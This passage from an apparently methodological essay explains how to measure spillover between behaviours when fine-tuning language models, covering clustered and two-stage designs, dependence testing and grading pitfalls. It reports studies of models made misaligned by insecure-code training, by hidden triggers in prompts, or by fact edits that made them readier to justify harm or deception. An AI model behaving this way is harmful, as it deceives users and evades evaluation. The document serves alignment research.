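| 3 | Honesty and humility 0.92, cooperation 0.78, rule-based ethics 0.75 |
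| None clearly | Utilitarian ethics −0.29, self-preservation −0.07 |

Hunter and colleagues checked how closely the factors agree between models by comparing each model's loadings with the average of the other two. They used a similarity score on which 0.85 conventionally counts as the same factor. Every comparison scored at least 0.92, while shuffled data rarely exceeded 0.58. This is good evidence that the groups are not specific to one model. It is weaker evidence about fine-tuning in particular, because the 14 to 18 supervised fine-tunes per model supported only one or two factors when analysed alone.

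The three factors leave about half of the variance unexplained. Some of this half comes from noise and from changes that affect one trait alone, such as part of the effect of training on that trait, and these do not harm a clustered design. But some comes from spillover between particular pairs of traits, which clustering cannot contain if the two traits belong to different groups.

Some of these pairs have very large effects. Of nine large spillovers that Hunter and colleagues highlight, only one, from virtue ethics to spitefulness, links two traits on the same factor. These traits load on the factor with opposite signs, so spitefulness should fall when virtue ethics rises, but training on virtue ethics raised it by 0.56 standard deviations. The other eight cross from one factor to another or involve a trait that belongs to none. Hunter and colleagues picked most of these cases because they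 were surprising, so spillovers outside a shared factor are probably less dominant in the matrix as a whole.

Some less surprising effects also cross the boundaries between groups. Training on honesty and humility, which are on the third factor, lowered narcissism, which is on the first, by 0.59. Training on spitefulness raised power-seeking by 0.43. A team that trained one of these groups and held out another would therefore still have contaminated controls.

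A factor also differs from the kind of family a clustered experiment needs. It groups traits that move together across many interventions, but does not identify which traits change when a given trait is trained. Two traits can share a factor because training a third moves both, even if training either one has no effect on the other. The factors come from runs that each targeted a single trait, so they cannot show whether spillovers add up when a team trains seven related traits at once.

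Randomizing over the three groups would also make a very small experiment, because drawing one group to train allows only three possible draws per run. The groups are better suited to choosing a few held-out behaviours. For example, a team training against sycophancy could avoid using power-seeking or narcissism as a control, and test any remaining candidates separately.

### Choosing clusters from a spillover matrix

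A team that has a spillover matrix from pilot runs can use it to choose clusters directly. Holtz and colleagues score a set of clusters by the absolute value of the sum of all spillovers B_ij between units in different clusters. A lower score means less bias when the researcher assigns each cluster by an independent coin toss. In the invented example, the two families score 8 × 4 × 0.5 = 16. Two groups that each contain half of both families score 40, because each behaviour then has two members of its own family outside its group.

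Airbnb did not know the real spillovers between listings, so Holtz and colleagues used a proxy, how often guests viewed two listings in the same session. Clustering removed 26 percent of the estimate from randomizing listings individually in areas where the clusters were good by this measure, and 15 percent where they were poor. Better clusters are expected to remove more, but the difference was not statistically significant, even with millions of listings.

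Positive and negative spillovers cancel in the score's sum, so two clusters can get a perfect score while strongly affecting each other. This is acceptable when only the average effect over all behaviours matters. A team that wants to interpret individual behaviours should instead sum the squared spillovers between clusters, after subtracting drift from the matrix, because drift makes every behaviour seem to affect every other.

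Eight behaviours can be divided into two groups of four in only 35 ways, so a computer can score them all. Dividing 24 traits into four groups of six allows about 96 billion ways, so a faster method is needed. A common one is the Louvain algorithm, which starts with every unit in its own cluster and keeps moving units to the neighbouring cluster where their ties most exceed what chance would produce. It then treats each cluster as a single unit and repeats the process.

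Louvain tends to produce a few giant clusters, so Min and colleagues added a penalty for joining a cluster that has grown past half the maximum size. If a cluster still exceeds the maximum at the end, the algorithm splits off its most weakly connected members. On a network of 550,000 people in one Chinese city, these changes reduced the largest cluster from about 109,000 people to 37,000, while the share of ties inside clusters fell only from 55 to 51 percent. An alignment team faces the same trade-off on a smaller scale, because one huge family of behaviours might contain most of the spillover but would leave almost nothing to randomize.

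The matrix is noisy when it comes from one run per behaviour, so an algorithm that searches billions of groupings will find some that look good by luck. The team should therefore choose its clusters with one set of pilot runs and score them with another.

### Varying the share of behaviours trained

Under pure cluster randomization, no held-out behaviour has trained relatives, so researchers cannot measure spillover within a family. *Two-stage randomization*, which Hudgens and Halloran (2008) developed for vaccine trials, solves this problem. Researchers first randomly assign each group a *saturation*, the share of its members they will treat, and then randomly choose which members to treat.

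The method assumes *partial interference*, meaning that people can affect others in their own group but not in other groups. This assumption is often doubtful for towns or schools, since people travel between them. Separate training runs satisfy it well, so a team can treat each run as a group and assign it a saturation. No published alignment study appears to have done this either.

A small version of the hypothetical experiment could have eight runs, plus measurements of the model before fine-tuning. Four runs train two randomly chosen behaviours in each family, and the other four train every behaviour.

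| Saturation | Runs | Gain if trained | Gain if held out | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Untouched model | – | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 4 | 26 | 8 | 17 |
| 100% | 4 | 31 | – | 31 |

The team can read four effects from this table:

| Effect | Comparison | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Trained minus held-out behaviours, both at 50% | 26 − 8 = 18 |
| Spillover | Held-out behaviours at 50% minus the same behaviours at 0% | 8 − 0 = 8 |
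| Total | Trained behaviours at 50% minus the same behaviours at 0% | 26 − 0 = 26 |
| Overall | All behaviours at 50% minus all behaviours at 0% | 17 − 0 = 17 |

The overall effect of raising saturation from 0 to 100 percent is 31 points. In the table, trained behaviours gain another 5 points when saturation rises from 50 to 100 percent, only because more of the other behaviours are in training.

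Four runs per saturation would be enough for effects of this size. With the invented standard deviation of 3 points between runs, the standard error of the spillover effect is at most 3/√4 = 1.5 points. Averaging over several held-out behaviours would reduce it further unless their noise moves together.

These effects are specific to the saturations the team chose. A direct effect at 50 percent need not hold at 90 percent, where many scores might already be near their ceiling. Karwa and colleagues distinguish such effects, which average over a policy such as "train half of the behaviours", from comparisons between two fixed lists of behaviours. The amount of data also matters. If each behaviour has 1,000 examples, the run at 100 percent is twice as long as the run at 50 percent, unless the team adds neutral examples to the shorter runs.

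Families within one run would make poor groups for this design because training one family can also change another. When the team trains half of the deference family and none of the fabrication family, the held-out deference behaviours gain 7 points and the fabrication behaviours gain 4. If the team used the fabrication family as its 0 percent group, it would report a spillover of 3 points instead of 7.

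Adding runs at 25 and 75 percent would let the team separate drift from the spillover that grows with training. At saturations of 25, 50 and 75 percent, the held-out behaviours in the invented example gain 5.5, 8 and 10.5 points. A straight line through these values gives a gain of 3 points at zero saturation, while the untouched model has a gain of 0, so the drift is 3 points. With real scores, the trend might curve near zero, so the team should check the result against a few runs that train only one behaviour.

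## Testing for contamination, and measurement faults that imitate or hide it

Clustered and saturation designs need many training runs. Before committing to one, a team can test whether its behaviours affect one another at all. It also has to check its measurements, because a poorly built test can show a false link between behaviours or hide a real one.

### Dependence testing

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, faced the same problem in pretraining. They ran ten experiments inside one training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and changed 1.8 percent of its training data in total. One experiment added facts about fictional entities, another added mathematical puzzles, and another planted a trigger that makes the model repeat its prompt. Sharing a run is valid only if no experiment changes another's outcome. They check this with short trial runs, a method they call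 *continual pretraining dependence testing*:

1. Take a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model.
2. Train it for 100 steps, with one experiment's data making up about 1 percent of the text.
3. Measure the outcomes of all the experiments, and subtract the scores the model gets without the added data.
4. Return to the same checkpoint and repeat with the next experiment's data, until every experiment has had its own trial run.
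5. Make one more trial run with the data from all the experiments, about 10 percent of the text.

The result is a spillover matrix with an extra row. For three of the eight behaviours in the invented example, it would look like this:

| Trained in the trial run (invented gains) | Inventing citations | Inventing quotations | Praising weak work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing citations | 23 | 5 | 3.5 |
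| Inventing quotations | 5 | 23 | 3.5 |
| Praising weak work | 3.5 | 3.5 | 23 |
| All eight behaviours | 31 | 31 | 31 |

The last row compares how much a behaviour gains in a run that trains everything with how much it gains when trained alone. Here it gains 8 points more in the run that trains everything. This difference combines small spillovers that would be hard to see individually, although helpful and harmful ones can cancel out.

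Bordt and Pawelczyk also applied the method to ten standard benchmarks, which earlier work had suggested were related. They inserted the correct answers to one benchmark at a time and measured accuracy on all ten. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. Many other pairs affected each other. The gains were larger on average when the model trained on all the answers together.

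They found no dependence among their own experiments. Each experiment's effect on the outcomes of the others was small and statistically insignificant, and the experiments had similar effects alone and together. The same held for a later checkpoint and for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The test covered only nine of the ten experiments, because the tenth concerns what a model memorizes when certain texts are missing from its entire training, and the checkpoint had already been trained on those texts.

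### What a null result can show

To separate real changes from noise, Bordt and Pawelczyk trained a checkpoint for 2,000 steps without inserting anything and measured its scores every 100 steps. A change counts as real only if it is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of these 20 scores. This strict rule can miss real changes. If scores in the invented example fluctuated with a standard deviation of 3 points, that gap would average about 11 points. Neither the spillovers of 5 and 3.5 points nor the 8-point difference in the last row would count, so the team would wrongly conclude that its behaviours were independent.

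The real scores were steadier, with accuracy on the mathematical puzzles fluctuating by about 1 point in the larger models. But the puzzles' own effect in the 13-billion-parameter model was only 7.6 points, so spillover a tenth that size could still have gone unnoticed.

Knopov and Shvai offer a sounder basis for a null result, which is to check that the whole confidence interval lies within a margin chosen in advance. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* uses this check to test whether inoculation prompting works equally well on models whose pretraining was already designed to improve alignment. The method, proposed in *Inoculation Prompting*, adds to the training prompts an instruction that openly asks for an unwanted trait, then removes it for testing. The fine-tuned model shows much less of the trait than one trained on the same data without the instruction. The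 method's effect on the alignment-pretrained models matched its effect on an ordinary model to within 3 percentage points. But a strong instruction reduced emergent misalignment from about 7 percent to 0.3 percent or less, so a margin of 3 points is more than two fifths of the effect. The result rules out a large interaction between inoculation prompting and alignment pretraining, but not a moderate one.

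The independence of Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiments is weak evidence about alignment behaviours. Most of their outcomes were narrow, such as recalling an invented fact or reacting to a rare string of characters, and each experiment changed a small part of the data. They warn that dependence is more likely when experiments target similar behaviours or change much of the data, and an alignment fine-tune often does both. Their benchmarks are a closer parallel, since several test related knowledge. A trial of 100 steps could also miss spillover that appears late, as it did in Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code models.

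The procedure is well suited to fine-tuning. Bordt and Pawelczyk needed short trials because repeating pretraining would have taken too much compute, but a team often has enough compute to repeat a complete fine-tune. It can then run each trial several times, and at full length to avoid the problem of late spillover.

### Comparing individual and clustered assignment

Another test uses the fact that interference affects different designs differently. If units do not affect one another, randomizing them individually and randomizing them in clusters give the same estimate on average. A clear difference between the two estimates is therefore evidence of interference. Holtz and colleagues' experiment on Airbnb compared designs in this way to measure bias. Saveski, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Detecting Network Effects*, describe the formal test:

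1. Divide the units into clusters of equal size.
2. Randomly send some clusters to arm A and the rest to arm B.
3. In arm A, ignore the clusters and randomize each unit separately.
4. In arm B, treat or hold out whole clusters at random.
5. Estimate the effect in each arm, subtract one estimate from the other, and divide by the standard error of the difference.

The test needs no model of how interference spreads, and the clusters can come from general knowledge instead of a recorded network. Poor clusters do not cause false alarms, but they make interference harder to detect. Pouget-Abadie, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2017), in *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms*, show why with the model

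Y_i = α + βz_i + γρ_i + noise,

where ρ_i is the treated share of unit i's neighbours. The full effect is β + γ. With many units and clusters, individual assignment estimates about β, while clustered assignment estimates about β + γρ_C, where ρ_C is the average share of a unit's neighbours that belong to its own cluster. The expected difference between the designs is γρ_C in size, so it vanishes if the clusters contain no neighbours.

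They tried the test on a change to how LinkedIn ranks posts in users' feeds. Their 3,000 clusters contained only 28 percent of the connections between users, so under this model the difference would reflect just over a quarter of the interference. The two estimates still differed, with a p-value of 0.048. This is modest evidence, because the difference was about two standard errors and their stricter rule, which assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, requires about 4.5. Saveski and colleagues report two experiments on the platform, one of which gave a significant result. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) describes a system that runs both kinds of trial side by side by default. Running both also shows afterwards whether clustering was worthwhile.

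An alignment team would use separate runs for the two arms, assigning each behaviour independently at random in one set of runs and each family independently at random in the other. Without drift, the invented example gives estimates of 20 and 26 points, and the difference of 6 points is the spillover within families. With 16 runs per set and the invented standard deviation of 3 points between runs, the standard error of that difference would be about 2.4 points for a single behaviour. Separate runs also remove a weakness of the original design, in which users in arm A can affect users in arm B.

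The test can miss interference. If the spillover in the example existed only between families, both designs would give 20, so the test would find no difference. A significant difference also doesn't show which estimate is better. In the version of the example where the two families harm each other by 1.5 points per trained behaviour, flipping a coin for each behaviour gives the correct full effect, but flipping one for each family does not.

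### Negative controls

A *negative control* is an outcome that the treatment cannot affect but the suspected error can. If it changes, something other than the treatment is the cause. Pouget-Abadie and colleagues used one in the LinkedIn experiment. Before looking at the results, they compared the two arms on the change in users' engagement over a period that ended before the launch. The new ranking could not have affected engagement in that period, so a difference would have meant that the arms differed from the start. They found no significant difference (p = 0.68).

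Researchers who subtract a held-out behaviour also treat it as a negative control, but they rarely have grounds to say that training cannot affect it. When Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, for example, its compliance with harmful requests rose after the neutral fine-tunes as well as after training on cooperation. When the score for such a behaviour changes, researchers cannot tell whether the grading changed or training affected the behaviour.

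Training cannot affect some outcomes, such as the grades of answers the original model has already given. A team can store those answers and grade them again alongside the fine-tuned model's answers. Any shift in the stored answers' grades must come from the grader. The team can also collect fresh answers from the original model, which would reveal a change in the sampling settings or the prompts.

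In the invented example, scores on the held-out behaviours rose by 12 points. If the stored and the fresh answers both score 4 points higher than before, the new grader accounts for those 4 points and spillover accounts for the other 8.

### Looking for changes nobody listed

All these tests cover only behaviours that the team thought to measure. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, search for the others by comparing a model's free-form answers before and after a change:

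1. Sort a large set of prompts into groups on similar topics, and have both models answer the same prompts.
2. Show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from one group, and ask it to describe how the two models differ. The description is a hypothesis.
3. Give a second language model the hypothesis and a new answer, without revealing which model wrote the answer. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of one model rather than the other.
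4. Test whether the ratings separate the two models' answers better than chance.
5. Correct for the number of hypotheses, and summarize those that pass.

The last step uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among those that pass, here to 5 percent. It ranks the p-values of the m hypotheses from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and counts the first k as findings. With 135 hypotheses, if only one finding passes, its p-value must be below about 0.0004, and if ten pass, the largest of their p-values must be below about 0.004.

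Pope and colleagues first planted known differences by instructing a copy of a model to adopt one of 36 personas. They searched with prompts about other personas and repeated this four times for each. In every case, at least one group of prompts produced a hypothesis that matched the planted persona, and on average 65 percent of the groups did. The differences were large, with a typical hypothesis having an AUC of 0.94. This means that 94 percent of the time, an answer from one model got a higher rating than an answer from the other, while guessing would give 50 percent.

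They then examined three real changes to models. In the first, a Llama model was trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. In the second, researchers edited a model's parameters directly to change ten facts. In the third, researchers fine-tuned a model to try to remove its knowledge of Harry Potter. The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three searches. The persona prompts concern values and personality, the BOLD prompts can draw out stereotypes, and the TruthfulQA questions invite common misconceptions.

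| Change | Persona, of 135 | BOLD, of 50 | TruthfulQA, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten edited facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Removing Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The edited model brought up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in response to unrelated prompts, probably because one of the edits concerned Tirana. It was also more willing to justify harm or deception. The standard persona test, which compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the answer, showed almost no change in this model. The model that had unlearned Harry Potter seemed unchanged on the persona prompts, but it gave vaguer and less accurate answers on BOLD. No hypothesis about it had an AUC above 0.644, so the damage was mild.

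The search's findings depend on the prompts, and Pope and colleagues note that it can miss rare failures. The hypotheses also tend to combine several differences, so one can pass even if part of it is wrong. Each search compares only two models, so a difference could also come from the random seed. A team could first run the search on two neutral fine-tunes to learn what ordinary variation looks like. Any difference beyond that variation can then be added to the list of behaviours and tested with its own questions and fresh runs. The search costs about nine cents per hypothesis, which is little compared with the cost of training.

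### Tests that overlap

If two tests partly measure the same thing, their scores can move together even when the behaviours do not. Suppose a tenth of the questions in the team's test for invented quotations concern invented citations. A 20-point gain on citations would then raise the quotations score by 2 points without any spillover, as much as the real spillover between neighbours in the hypothetical example. Subtracting the quotations score would bias the estimate in either case, but better questions would remove only the false spillover, and the team would need a different design to deal with real spillover.

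Hunter and colleagues used a five-stage filter to reduce this overlap before they trained anything:

1. *Probe*: give each grader answers that have nothing to do with its trait, and check that it declines to score them.
2. *Cross-score*: grade every reference answer on every other trait. Each question has a reference answer that shows the trait strongly and one that shows it weakly.
3. *Filter*: remove a question if its strong and weak answers also differ too much on more than one other trait.
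4. *Revise*: have a language model rewrite the removed questions, and keep the version with the least overlap.
5. *Replenish*: write new questions modelled on the good ones until each test is back to full size.

The third stage leaves some overlap because it allows questions that stray onto exactly one other trait. Filtering can also remove too much. Flattery and false agreement often occur together in ordinary conversation, so a test without such cases could understate how much they affect each other in use.

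The grader first discards any answer that it judges to give no evidence about the trait. This stops irrelevant answers from adding noise, but it can make the trait falsely appear to change if training affects which answers are kept. Suppose a model averages 80 on 50 easy questions and 20 on 50 hard ones, for an overall average of 50. If training makes the model change the subject on the hard questions, the grader discards those answers and the average rises to 80, although no answer has improved. A team should therefore report the share of discarded answers before and after training.

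Scores can also move together because one language model grades every behaviour. If that model favours a confident tone, for example, a fine-tune that changes the tone will move many scores at once. Grading a sample again with a different model helps to detect this. When Hunter and colleagues did so, the two graders agreed 98 percent of the time on whether to discard an answer. The rank correlation between their scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.95 depending on the trait, so some columns of the spillover matrix are more trustworthy than others. Two graders can still share a bias, which is a reason to include some human ratings.

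### Scores near the floor or ceiling

A score close to the end of its scale can hide real spillover. When Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated their trials on larger models, the gains were smaller. Training on the mathematical puzzles raised accuracy by 45.4 points in the smallest model, 18.2 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 7.6 in the 13-billion-parameter model. The 7-billion-parameter model already solved about 80 percent of the test puzzles, so it had much less room to improve.

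Suppose a held-out behaviour in the invented example starts at 97 out of 100. Spillover of 8 points can then raise its score by only 3. This makes it look like a fairly clean control, but it is useless as one because the new grader's 4 points cannot fully show up in its score either. A control with so little room to rise subtracts almost nothing, whether the model or the measurement changed. It could still reveal harmful spillover, because its score has plenty of room to fall.

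Hunter and colleagues handle this problem with an exclusion rule when they compare one trait's effect on another with the reverse effect. They call a trait a floor or ceiling trait if more than half of its original grades were at most 5 or at least 95. If such a trait barely moves, they treat the result as uninformative, not as evidence of no effect. Their log-odds scale cannot recover differences that are missing from the grades.

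The simplest remedy is to ask harder questions. A team can also measure the probability a model gives to a bad answer, which may change before the model chooses that answer. Betley and colleagues used this as a finer measure of misalignment in the Qwen model they followed through training. Reading the answers is still necessary, because the written answers of Pope and colleagues' edited model changed a good deal while its "yes" and "no" probabilities hardly moved.

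### Behaviour that appears only for familiar prompts

A test can miss a change in a held-out behaviour because its prompts differ from the training prompts. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models that became misaligned only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a particular word. Testing such a model without the trigger would show no change in any of the held-out behaviours used as controls.

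The cue can be unintentional. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers written as Python strings, the format closest to the training data, misaligned answers became more common in all the models trained on insecure code, including those that had shown no misalignment on the ordinary questions. They also trained GPT-4o to continue number sequences full of numbers with bad associations, such as 666. It gave the most misaligned answers when they gave a question the same structure as the training examples.

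Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call a trait *conditionalized* to a pattern if it is much stronger when the prompt contains that pattern than across varied prompts without it. In several of their experiments, training models with irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus, weakened the learned traits when the models were tested with other prompts. Even switching from one bland system prompt in training to another in testing made emergent misalignment from insecure code significantly less common. But in an experiment that taught a model to write in Spanish and in capital letters, irrelevant prompts made both traits generalize better. Each data point came from one random seed, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

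These results make the evidence for inoculation prompting harder to interpret, because the method always changes the prompt between training and testing. In most of the experiments, a fixed instruction also weakened traits the researchers wanted to keep. Riché and Warncke conclude that part of the method's apparent success can come from the changed prompt alone, but they cannot tell how much.

The same confusion arises when a team tests trained behaviours with prompts like those in the training data and held-out behaviours with ordinary ones. Suppose the average gains are:

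| Invented gains | Prompts like the training data | Ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviours | 26 | 12 |
| Held-out behaviours | 8 | 1 |

The team would see gains of 26 and 1, and wrongly conclude that its training was powerful and specific. The training is specific but less than half as powerful for ordinary users, and powerful but not specific for users whose prompts resemble the training data. Separately trained controls do not solve this problem, because comparing with the untouched model would give the same differences of 26 and 1.

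Riché and Warncke found that training with thousands of rephrasings of the inoculation instruction restored much of the lost generalization, but usually for unwanted traits as well as wanted ones. Rephrasing also changes the fine-tune that the team set out to evaluate. Testing every behaviour with both kinds of prompt fills in all four cells of the table without changing the fine-tune.
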